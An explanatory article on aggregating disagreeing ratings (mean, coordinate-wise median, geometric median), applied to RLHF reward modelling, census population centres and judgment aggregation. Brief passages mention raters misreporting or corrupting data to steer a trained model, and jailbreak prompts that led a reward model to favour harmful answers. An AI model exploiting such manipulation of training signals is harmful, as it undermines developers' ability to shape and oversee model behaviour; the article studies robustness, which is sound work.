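# Mean, coordinate-wise median or geometric median: combining ratings from people who disagree

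## Ratings as points, and three ways to take their centre

The mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are three rules for choosing one point to represent a group of points. Geographers use them to locate the centre of a country's population. Statisticians use them to estimate a quantity from measurements, some of which may be wrong. People who train and test AI systems need such a rule because they ask many raters to judge a system's answers and must combine differing judgements into one verdict.

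Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of combining ratings from people who disagree. Developers collect judgements from raters (also called annotators or labelers), fit a reward model that predicts those judgements as a score, and then train the AI system to give answers that score well. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score even when raters disagree, so their differences are mostly averaged, though the developers never compute that average explicitly. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in several major open RLHF projects. Raters report how strongly they prefer one of two answers, on a scale with several steps. The developers reduce each report to one of two or three values (first answer better, second better, perhaps a tie) and train the reward model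 as if on the average of these. If seven raters out of ten prefer the first answer, the model learns to predict 0.7.

That procedure assumes that combining the raters' answers recovers a true signal when they disagree, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out. It also settles a question that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) leave open in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: whether the target should be an average, the view of a subgroup, a separate model for each person, or a robust summary that a few strange ratings cannot shift far. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues for making the combining step explicit so that people can audit, debate and adjust it, and proposes a vote among models of individual raters. Specifying a centre and computing it also makes the step explicit, but requires numerical judgements.

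### How a judgement becomes a point

A score vector is one rater's judgement written as a list of $d$ numbers, which we can treat as a point in $d$-dimensional space. When $d = 2$, this is a point on graph paper. We can't draw five-dimensional space, but distances in it work the same way.

Some raters produce score vectors directly. In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each person's judgement of an answer is a vector with $d = 5$, and no modelling is needed to obtain it.

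A vector can also hold one rater's scores for a set of answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Each participant saw up to four answers to a prompt and rated each with a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100, so four answers give a vector of four numbers. The participants wrote their own prompts, so two people's vectors concern different answers, and a centre of the two would mean nothing. Raters have to score the same answers, in the same order, before anyone can combine their vectors this way. One person's 80 may also mean the same as another's 60, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

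Many RLHF datasets offer neither kind of vector. They hold only pairwise choices ("this answer is better than that one"), and a pile of choices is not a point. It becomes one after someone fits a model to each rater separately:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of features, $\phi$. The list is long: 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, according to Liu and colleagues.
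2. The analyst assumes that the rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta \cdot \phi$, where the weights $\theta$ belong to that rater.
3. The Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices. The probability that the rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(\theta \cdot \phi_1 - \theta \cdot \phi_2)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a near-certain choice.
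4. The analyst looks for the $\theta$ that makes the rater's actual choices most probable. This is a logistic regression on the differences in features.

The fitted $\theta$ is then the rater's score vector. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fits one such vector to each rater and takes a median over the raters.

A few dozen choices cannot determine thousands of weights, so other researchers estimate fewer for each rater. They learn a handful of reward functions that all raters share, and describe each rater by the weights he or she puts on those functions. Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights.

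Such fitted points may not reflect real differences between raters, so an apparent outlier may simply be someone whom the model fitted badly. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a part common to everybody and a personal part. On artificial raters with built-in tastes, predicting a rater's choices from their own vector instead of a stranger's raised accuracy by 0.40. On PRISM and on Community Alignment, a large preference dataset from Meta, the gain was about zero. The Community Alignment test covered 200 people with a median of 225 choices each, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation there. Weaker differences, or ones that the features encode in another way, may still exist.

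Distances between raters' weights can also be misleading. Eldagla and colleagues note that one can mix and stretch the shared reward functions, and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. This does change the distances between the weights, so it is safer to measure distances between the full reward vectors that the weights produce, which stay the same.

### Three meanings of "closest"

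Suppose there are $N$ raters, $x_{ik}$ is the score that rater $i$ gave item $k$, and $c$ is a candidate for the centre. All three rules pick the $c$ that is closest to the raters in total, but they measure closeness differently.

- The mean has the smallest sum of squared straight-line distances, $\sum_i \sum_k (c_k - x_{ik})^2$. To compute it, average each score. Geographers call it the centroid.
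- The coordinate-wise median has the smallest sum of city-block distances, $\sum_i \sum_k |c_k - x_{ik}|$. City-block distance adds up the differences on each score, like the length of a taxi ride through a grid of streets. To compute this centre, take the middle value of each score separately. On a map it goes by the name of median center or cross median.
- The geometric median has the smallest sum of ordinary straight-line distances, $\sum_i \sqrt{\sum_k (c_k - x_{ik})^2}$, and so the smallest average distance (many people believe that this is true of the mean). It has no general formula, and computers approach it step by step.

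*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) uses these definitions for panels of language-model raters, where each judgement is a list of $d$ attribute scores, each between 0 and a maximum $K$.

The square root in the geometric median's total covers all the scores at once, so the best value for one score depends on the others. Without a root across all the scores, the total splits into a separate sum for each score, and one can find the best helpfulness score while ignoring correctness. This makes the mean and the coordinate-wise median easy to compute. With only one score, the root of the squared difference is the absolute difference, so the two medians coincide.

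### Five raters

Suppose five raters score one answer from 0 to 10 on two attributes, say helpfulness and correctness, and give (6,7), (8,7), (7,6), (7,8) and (7,7). These points form a small cross with one rater in the middle, and the mean, coordinate-wise median and geometric median are all (7,7).

If the fifth rater gives (0,0) instead of (7,7), the helpfulness scores become 6, 8, 7, 7 and 0, with a mean of 5.6. The correctness scores contain the same five numbers, so the mean moves to (5.6,5.6). In order, the scores on each attribute are 0, 6, 7, 7, 8, so the coordinate-wise median stays at (7,7). The geometric median shifts slightly, to about (6.69,6.69).

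| Point | Sum of squared distances | Sum of city-block distances | Sum of straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (5.6,5.6) | **82.40** | 22.40 | 16.39 |
| Coordinate-wise median (7,7) | 102.00 | **18.00** | 13.90 |
| Geometric median (6.69,6.69) | 94.23 | 18.62 | **13.67** |

Each centre has the smallest total in its own column (in bold), so all three are correct, each by a different measure.

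The mean of 5.6 on each attribute matches nobody's opinion, since four raters gave at least 6 on both attributes and the fifth gave 0. This happens because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. Moving the centre from (7,7) to (5.6,5.6) reduces the fifth rater's squared distance from 98 to 62.72, a drop of 35.28, and raises the other four raters' squared distances by 15.68 in total, so the sum falls. With plain distances, the same move reduces the fifth rater's distance by 1.98 but increases the others' by 4.47 in total, so the sum rises.

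The two medians are harder to separate by the sum of straight-line distances, which at (7,7) is less than 2% above its minimum. The coordinate-wise median does not always stay in place as it does here, where two of the other four raters gave exactly 7 on each attribute. If those four had given 5, 6, 8 and 9 on helpfulness, replacing the fifth rater's 7 with a 0 would have moved the middle value from 7 to 6. A single bad rater is also a mild test, and it does not show a centre's breakdown point, which is the share of bad raters it can withstand.

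### Why a rater may stand far from the rest

The rater at (0,0) is an outlier, a rater whose score vector lies far from most others. Scores like these can arise in at least three ways, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

One possible cause of a rating at (0,0) is error. Acharya and colleagues describe how this can happen when a language model acts as a judge. If the model returns garbled output, the software that reads its scores may default to zero for every attribute. Across 13 judges this happened on average in 0.6% of cases on one set of answers and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge failed on 33% of one multilingual set. People make mistakes too, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, instructions and interface design among the things that alter their judgements. A judge that gives every answer top marks is also in error, but its point would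 be (10,10), less than half as far from (7,7) as the rater at (0,0).

Another is manipulation. A rater who privately thinks that the answer deserves a 5 may report a 0 to pull the result down. Kleine Buening and colleagues study labelers who misreport so that the trained system will suit their own preferences. They contrast this with research on adversarial corruption, which assumes that someone has tampered with a fixed share of the data. A rule that removes the gain from misreporting may bring back honest ratings from strategic raters, but it would not deter someone who only wants to damage the data.

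A rater may also have read the answer carefully and found it worthless. Such honest dissent is common. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each participant picked a favourite among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts, and some answers leaned towards one pole of a value dimension. Averaging the choices gave every participant a position on two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression. The positions cluster around the middle, but in every country a substantial proportion of people fall clearly into each of the four corners. These people understood the question, and there are enough of them to form groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also warns against treating disagreement only as measurement error, since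 it can come from ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or plural values.

All three centres depend only on where the points lie, so they treat the parser failure, the liar and the dissenter identically. The filters that dataset builders apply before averaging have the same limitation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later Nvidia dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings of each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and rounded their average. Applied to the helpfulness scores above, that rule would discard the 0 and either the 6 or the 8, and return 7, whatever the reason for the 0.

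The HelpSteer2 team used a similar filter, and its figures show how hard it is to tell afterwards what a filter removed. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.706, and then to 0.791 in the final data. The rise came partly from clearer guidelines, which reduce error, and partly from dropping people and ratings that disagreed with the rest. By the end, the team had excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ through subjectivity or individual preference as well as through misunderstanding, so some of the gain in agreement may have come from removing real differences of opinion.

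## Taking the mean, and what it does not minimise

To prove that the mean has the smallest sum of squared distances to the raters, start with a single score. Let $m$ be the average of the raters' scores $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and let $c$ be any candidate for the centre. Write each difference $c - x_i$ as $(c - m) + (m - x_i)$, square it, and add up over the raters:

$$\sum_i (c - x_i)^2 = \sum_i (m - x_i)^2 + N(c - m)^2 + 2(c - m)\sum_i (m - x_i)$$

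The last sum is zero because the differences from the mean cancel. The total at $c$ is therefore the total at the mean plus $N(c-m)^2$, which is positive unless $c = m$. With $d$ scores, the sum of squared straight-line distances is the sum of $d$ such totals, one for each score, so it is smallest at the point whose coordinates are the $d$ means.

The earlier table provides a check. The point (7,7) is 1.4 away from the five raters' mean on each attribute, so its total should exceed the mean's 82.40 by $5 \times (1.4^2 + 1.4^2) = 19.60$. The total in the table is 102.00, as expected.

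### Why a distant rater pulls harder

Suppose we move the centre a tiny step $\varepsilon$ straight towards a rater at distance $D$. The rater's distance falls by $\varepsilon$, however large $D$ is. The squared distance falls by $D^2 - (D - \varepsilon)^2$, which is about $2D\varepsilon$, so the same step towards a rater ten times as far away reduces that rater's squared distance by about ten times as much.

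The mean is the point where these pulls balance. On helpfulness, the first four ratings are above the mean of 5.6 by 0.4, 2.4, 1.4 and 1.4, which add up to 5.6. The fifth is 5.6 below the mean, which offsets the other four combined.

The mean gives every rater the same weight, but that weight multiplies the rater's score. A rater who changes a score by $t$ therefore moves the mean by $t/N$, so the fifth rater's switch from 7 to 0 lowered it by $7/5 = 1.4$. On a scale with no limits, a single rater could move the mean any distance.

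### The mean does not minimise average distance

Suppose five raters rate an answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The mean is 2 and the median is 1. The ratings' total distance from the mean is $1+1+1+1+4 = 8$, while their total distance from the median is $0+0+0+0+5 = 5$. The sum of squared distances is smaller for the mean, at 20, than for the median, at 25.

Morrison pointed out in *The FedEx Problem* (2010) that this mistaken belief is common. It may survive because the same point often minimises both totals. When ratings are symmetrical, as they were before the fifth rater switched to (0,0), the mean and both medians coincide, so it is easy to overlook which total the mean minimises.

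### The Census Bureau's mistake

The US Census Bureau made this mistake in its bulletin on the 1920 census. Every census since 1790 has an official center of population, which is a mean. It is the point where a flat, weightless map of the country would balance if every resident weighed the same. The bulletin said that the whole population could gather at this point "with the minimum aggregate travel" if everyone travelled in a straight line, but the point that minimises total travel is the geometric median.

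In 1926 the Bureau corresponded about this with the American Statistical Association and a group of interested people, and then removed the references to travel. W. C. Eells explained the error in "A mistaken conception of the center of population", published in the association's journal in 1930, and the journal's editor added a note later in the same volume. Morrison takes the Bureau's words from Eells and the account of the correspondence from the editor.

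The current definition, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Centers of Population*, mentions only balance. The U.S. Census Bureau (2011) added in its description of the method that it did not mean to promote this center as the pre-eminent measure of where people live.

Journalists have made a different mistake, describing the mean center as if it were the median center. When the Bureau placed the 1930 mean center on a farm near Linton, Indiana, *Time* reported that equal numbers of Americans lived in every direction from the town. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population and Geographic Centers* puts the 1930 median center, whose two lines each split the population in half, about 135 miles further east and 78 miles further north, so more than half the country lived east of Linton and more than half lived north of it.

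The same thing happened in Missouri ninety years later. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Centers of Population for the 2020 Census* lists the mean center at 37.415725 N, 92.346525 W, near the town of Hartville. Missouri Life wrote that the same number of people live north and south of this point, and east and west of it, but that is true of the 2020 median center, which is roughly 270 miles away in Gibson County, Indiana. Geographers have had trouble with the definitions too. Stoddard's *Where is the Median Center?* (1993) noted confusion over what "median center" means.

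The two centers are so far apart because people on the West Coast live a long way from everybody else. The mean center depends on how far west they live, while the median center depends only on their being west of the median line. The Bureau's tables give the 1950 centers both with and without Alaska and Hawaii, which had less than 1% of the population. Including them shifts the mean center by about 11.5 miles, mostly westward, and the median center by about 5. If all these extra people had lived in Illinois, the median line would have shifted just as far, but the mean center would hardly have moved.

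### Where the point of least travel is

Morrison asked where a delivery company should put its hub if anyone in the United States is equally likely to send a parcel to anyone else. The best location is the population's geometric median.

He used the 2000 census, which lists the population of each of 65,443 census tracts in the 50 states, along with the latitude and longitude of the tract's population center. For each candidate hub, his program calculated the distance to every tract along a great circle (the shortest route over the Earth's surface), multiplied it by the tract's population, and added up the results. He tried candidates at whole degrees of latitude and longitude, and each took about two seconds.

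The best hub was 39° N, 87° W, in Greene County, Indiana, with an average distance of 795 miles. The Bureau's mean center was 275 miles away, in Phelps County, Missouri. The median center, rounded to the nearest degree, was the same point as the best hub.

The 275-mile figure is approximate for two reasons. The grid uses whole degrees, so the true best point could be some tens of miles from the best grid point. The Bureau also computes its mean as if the map were flat, with a correction for the way degrees of longitude narrow towards the pole. Morrison gives the example of two people at latitude 35°, one near San Luis Obispo in California and the other near Charlotte in North Carolina. The Bureau's formula puts their center at latitude 35°, but the halfway point on the shortest route between them is 116 miles further north. This may explain some of the gap between the mean center and the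 best hub. Scores don't lie on a curved surface, so averaging ratings doesn't have this problem.

The extra travel from choosing the wrong point is also smaller than the gap suggests, because total distance changes slowly near its minimum. Memphis, where FedEx has its hub, is 315 miles from the best point, yet its average distance to the population is 843 miles, only 6% more than from the best point. If we only wanted a low average distance, a centre in the wrong state might do well enough. The centre's location matters more when people read it as the group's opinion, as they do with ratings.

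### Averages that nobody chose

Papers on AI training often introduce the average as part of a definition. Kleine Buening and colleagues define the goal of training as the average of the $k$ labelers' utilities, with a weight of $1/k$ on each. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) similarly describes the standard RLHF pipeline as averaging, with equal weights, each annotator's probability of preferring one answer to another. It calls the result a "pooled win probability".

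Weighting raters equally assumes that they are all equally reliable and have an equal claim to be heard. In practice the weights may not be equal. The usual training loss adds up over comparisons, so someone who labelled 500 pairs counts ten times as much as someone who labelled 50. An alternative is to estimate the weights. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability while learning the rewards. That should help against careless raters, though a method that measures reliability by agreement may also give less weight to people who sincerely disagree.

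A pooled win probability is an average of choices, and it need not lead to the same result as an average of ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to assign any reward to any answer. The Borda count is a voting rule that orders answers by their average rank. An answer's count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

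The proof resembles the one for the mean. At the best fit, no small change in the reward $r(a)$ of an answer $a$ can improve the predictions. For the Bradley–Terry model, this requires

$$\sum_b \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and we count an answer as beating itself half the time. The errors in the predicted win rates cancel, just as the differences from a mean do. The right-hand side grows with the Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward.

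We can also get the Borda count from individual ratings by replacing each rater's score for an answer with the share of answers that the rater puts below it, then taking the mean of those shares. Pooling comparisons therefore computes a mean of ranks. No rank can lie far from the others, so a rater who detests an answer lowers its mean rank no more than one who narrowly puts it last.

### What ranks leave out

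Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. That information matters a great deal to the low-income minority.

Suppose four users give 5 to an answer that mentions the grant and 6 to one that doesn't, while a fifth user gives them 10 and 1. The mean rating is 6 with the grant and 5 without. But four of the users choose the answer without it, so a reward model trained on their choices gives that answer the higher reward. If the developers had collected ratings and fitted the reward model by least squares, the rewards would have been the means, and the answer that mentions the grant would have had the higher reward.

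If the fifth user's ratings were 6 and 5 instead of 10 and 1, all five people would make the same choices as before, but the means would be 5.2 with the grant and 5.8 without. The answer with the higher mean would change although the comparisons would not, so no method that uses only the comparisons can get both cases right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. Real raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, and do so more often when the gap is small, so their choices give some information about strength of feeling. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this information is still not always enough to identify the answer with the highest mean.

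Whether ranks are worse than ratings depends on why someone feels strongly. The low-income student has a good reason, but Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. In some common situations, such as when raters differ only by random noise that is spread the same way for every answer, the Borda count and the mean normally put the answers in the same order.

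A Borda count is not a majority vote either. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The win rates are then:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | **0.7** |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average, because nobody puts it last. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

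### What has followed since 2023

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments, and find the result in nearly its present form in a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites the result as a lemma.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in the same paper learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Ranking answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13.4% in the better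 of two versions, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Halpern and colleagues survey later work, which has mostly looked for ways the implicit vote goes wrong. One problem is near-duplicates. If we add three paraphrases of B to the example above, and raters choose between B and its paraphrases at random, B's average win rate falls to $(0.4 + 1.0 + 3 \times 0.5)/5 = 0.58$. A's stays at 0.6, so A now comes out ahead although nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training has this weakness, and proposed giving less weight to answers in crowded regions. Their fix requires someone to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

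Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, to remove noise. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, this change alone would make A the winner.

The Borda result also assumes that the model can set each answer's reward independently. Real reward models compute all rewards from shared parameters, so a change that improves the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. A true Borda count never does this. Their examples are constructed, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in practice.

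Gölz and colleagues studied how much mean rating a developer could lose, in the worst case, by relying on comparisons. They used ratings between 0 and 1 and a number $\eta$ that is larger the more reliably raters pick the answer they like better. When $\eta$ is large, the best possible mean rating in the worst case is at least about $\eta$ times that of the Borda winner, and at most on the order of $\eta^2$ times. With one comparison from each rater, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback achieves that figure without a reward model, by looking for the mix of answers that does best in raters' pairwise choices against its toughest opponent.

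Asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one may be a simpler solution. Under fairly mild conditions, two are enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each is. Developers could then decide openly whether to maximise the mean or something else.

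## Taking the median of each score separately

In a table of ratings with one row per rater and one column per score, the coordinate-wise median is the list of middle entries after each column is sorted separately. *Computing the Oja Median in R* (2016) credits Hayford with first describing it in 1902 and regards it as the first extension of the median to more than one dimension.

With an even number of raters, there are two middle scores. If four raters give helpfulness scores of 5, 6, 8 and 9, every value from 6 to 8 is a median. The usual choice is the halfway point, 7. Always taking the lower middle score, here 6, keeps the result on the raters' own scale. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) points out that the halfway rule can reward a rater for exaggerating, and taking the lower score also avoids this problem.

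If a rater skips a score, you can leave that rater out of that column and keep the rest of the row. Filling the gap with a zero would turn a missing opinion into a very low one. The geometric median can't handle gaps this way, since a straight-line distance needs every score. But leaving raters out means that different columns may come from different panels. If only suspicious raters check an answer's facts, its correctness score will come from a harsher group than its helpfulness score.

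If some raters count for more than others, we sort the column and add up the weights from the lowest score until the running total reaches half of all the weight. The score where we stop is the weighted median. In the five-rater example with the fifth rater at (0,0), the helpfulness scores in order are 0, 6, 7, 7 and 8. If the rater who gave 6 has a weight of 3 and the others have 1 each, half the total weight is 3.5. The running total is 1 after the first score and 4 after the second, so the weighted median is 6. If the running total lands exactly on half, there is a range of medians, as with an even number of raters.

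### Why this minimises city-block distance

For each score, the median minimizes the total distance to the raters' ratings. Raising a candidate value $c$ by a small step $\varepsilon$ moves it $\varepsilon$ closer to every rating above it and $\varepsilon$ further from all the others, so the total distance falls as long as more than half the ratings are above $c$. By the same argument, lowering $c$ reduces the total as long as more than half are below. At the median, at most half the ratings are above and at most half are below, so neither move reduces the total.

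The total city-block distance is the sum of a separate total for each score, so the same argument applies to each one. If the raters are weighted, the argument holds with their combined weight in place of their number.

### What speaks for it

The method is simple enough to check by eye, and the units of each score don't matter. If the developers stretch the helpfulness scale from 0–10 to 0–100, the helpfulness median goes from 7 to 70 and the correctness median stays at 7. With an odd number of raters, the same rater's score remains the median even if the scale is stretched unevenly, as long as the scores stay in order.

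Stretching a score's scale evenly also leaves the mean unchanged once it is converted back to the old units, but an uneven stretch can change it. Either kind of stretch can change the geometric median, because stretching one score makes differences on it count for more in every distance. In the five-rater example, the stretch would move the geometric median's helpfulness score from 6.69 to about 6.94 in the old units.

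None of this helps when raters use the same scale differently.

Each median can also be explained without the other scores. Correctness is 7 because at least half the raters gave 7 or more and at least half gave 7 or less. A developer who gets a complaint about that number needs to check only the correctness ratings.

### The result depends on the questions

Suppose the five raters had instead reported the sum of helpfulness and correctness, and the difference, helpfulness minus correctness. The original scores can be recovered from these two numbers, so the raters would have provided the same information. Their sums are 13, 15, 13, 15 and 0, with a median of 13. Their differences are −1, 1, 1, −1 and 0, with a median of 0. A sum of 13 and a difference of 0 correspond to 6.5 on each attribute, so the centre moves from (7,7) to (6.5,6.5).

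A rubric that asked for helpfulness and the sum would give yet another answer:

| Questions | Median answers | Centre, as helpfulness and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, correctness | 7 and 7 | (7,7) |
| Sum, difference | 13 and 0 | (6.5,6.5) |
| Helpfulness, sum | 7 and 13 | (7,6) |

In the last row correctness comes out a full point below helpfulness, although the ratings treat the two attributes exactly alike.

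The mean is (5.6,5.6) in all three cases. The geometric median stays at (6.69,6.69) in the first two, because taking sums and differences only rotates the graph by 45 degrees and enlarges it, so the ratios between distances stay the same. It moves in the third case because the new questions change those ratios.

The coordinate-wise median can depend on the choice of axes even without an outlier. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the points (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1), whose coordinate-wise median is (1,1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, take the medians and rotate the result back, we get (1.5,1.5).

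By convention, geographers locate the median center where a north-south line and an east-west line cross, each splitting the population in half. The "median point" on a 1913 map on the University of South Florida's website was located the same way. Lines running north-east and north-west could also split the population equally, but they would generally cross somewhere else.

Helpfulness and correctness are less arbitrary than compass directions if people care about those qualities. The problem is worse for weights that an analyst has inferred from raters' choices, because the analyst can mix the shared reward functions in many equivalent ways. The coordinate-wise median of the weights could then depend on which mixture the analyst chose, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

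Statisticians can fix this with a method that *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) attributes to Chakraborty and Chaudhuri. They use some of the data points to set up new axes, take the medians of the remaining points along those axes, and convert the result back to the original axes. If the scores are then linearly recombined, the centre changes in the same way. With five scores, however, the method needs six raters to set up the axes and more to take the medians of, and many answers in HelpSteer2 had only three to five raters. Someone must also choose which raters set the axes, and the resulting scores are no longer easy to explain.

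Another option is to choose the axes at random, which Song (2026) studies in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median in the Euclidean Plane*. The benefit is a better guarantee on total straight-line distance. For fixed axes the guarantee follows from a short argument. Let $E(c)$ be the raters' total straight-line distance from a point $c$ and $B(c)$ their total city-block distance. Write $m$ for the coordinate-wise median and $g$ for the geometric median. In the plane, the city-block distance between two points is at least the straight-line distance and at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so

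$$E(m) \le B(m) \le B(g) \le \sqrt{2}\,E(g)$$

The middle step holds because $m$ minimises $B$. The coordinate-wise median's total is therefore at most about 41% above the minimum. With random axes, the expected total is at most $4/\pi$ times the minimum, or about 27% above it, a result that Song credits to Barak. But because the axes are random, two runs on the same ratings can produce different centres.

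### A centre outside the range of opinion

With two scores and an odd number of raters, the coordinate-wise median lies in the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the raters' points. If it lay outside, a straight line could separate it from all those points. Every rater would then be on a particular side of the median on at least one score, for example lower on helpfulness or lower on correctness. But fewer than half the raters are below the median on each score, so the two groups together can't include everyone.

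With three groups, the coordinate-wise median can fall outside the convex hull of the ratings. Suppose three raters each divide one unit of weight among helpfulness, correctness and safety, and each puts all of it on a different attribute: (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each attribute gets two zeros and a one, so the coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), which gives no weight to any of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this example, and also prove that the mean and the geometric median never leave the convex hull. Here both are (1/3,1/3,1/3).

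Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 is impossible with (0,0,0). In other cases, it can lose the median's advantage of keeping a weight that most raters chose. If the raters choose (0.6,0.4,0), (0.6,0,0.4) and (0,0.5,0.5), the medians are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.4. Rescaling lowers the first weight to 0.43, although two of the three raters wanted exactly 0.6.

When the coordinate-wise median falls outside the convex hull, it can also reverse a preference that every rater shares. Suppose the vectors are reward weights $\theta$, as in the first section, and three raters have (3,−1,−1), (−1,3,−1) and (−1,−1,3). If answer X scores one unit higher than answer Y on every feature, each rater prefers X by $3-1-1 = 1$. The coordinate-wise median is (−1,−1,−1), and a system trained with those weights would get 3 more units of reward for Y than for X.

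The coordinate-wise median is never farther from the mean than the root-mean-square distance of the raters from the mean, a known result that El-Mhamdi and colleagues restate. For the three raters who divided one unit of weight, the limit is 0.82 and the actual distance is 0.58.

### Yes/no questions

If we score yes as 1 and no as 0, the median of an odd number of ratings is the majority's answer. Taking the majority separately on each question is common. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), for example, labelled each election-related social media post by majority vote of three people, separately for each category, such as hate speech or satire.

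This works well enough when the questions are independent, but it can fail when they are logically connected. Suppose three raters review a chatbot's reply to a request:

| | The request is harmful | The reply complies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each rater is consistent. The majority answers are that the request is harmful and that the reply complies, but not both.

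This is the discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002) analyse in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager had already found it in courts, where a majority of judges may agree that there was a contract and a majority may agree that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. With more questions, even a unanimous conclusion can conflict with the majority's view of the reasons. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One doubts only that the danger is serious, another only that the device works, and the third only that they can afford it. All three therefore oppose the purchase, yet a majority accepts each of the reasons for it.

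Geometrically, the contradiction is another case of leaving the convex hull. The sum of the first two answers minus the third is 1 for each of the three raters of the chatbot's reply, but 2 for the majority answers. The mean and the geometric median are both (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which is inside the hull, but rounding them to yes-or-no answers produces the same contradiction.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can treat all raters alike, treat all questions alike, accept every combination of consistent opinions and always return a complete and consistent set of answers. The table is enough to prove this for three raters. Two of them accept "the request is harmful", two accept "the reply complies", and two accept "not both". A rule that treats raters and questions alike must give these three statements the same verdict. Accepting all three is a contradiction,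 and so is rejecting all three, because that means accepting "both" while denying that the request is harmful.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to ask only the first two questions and derive the third. The panel then concludes that the reply complied with a harmful request, although two of the three raters disagree. In the pay example, this procedure would overrule everybody. People may also disagree about which questions to treat as premises, since one person's premise can be another's conclusion. Asking only the third question, about "both", respects the majority's conclusion but gives no reasons for it.

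A second approach is to consider only consistent sets of answers and choose the one with the smallest total city-block distance, which for yes/no questions is the number of disagreements with the raters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* works this out for a court case with the same pattern of votes:

| Harmful, complies, both | Total disagreements |
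|---|---|
| yes, yes, no (inconsistent) | 3 |
| yes, yes, yes | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 4 |
| no, no, no | 5 |

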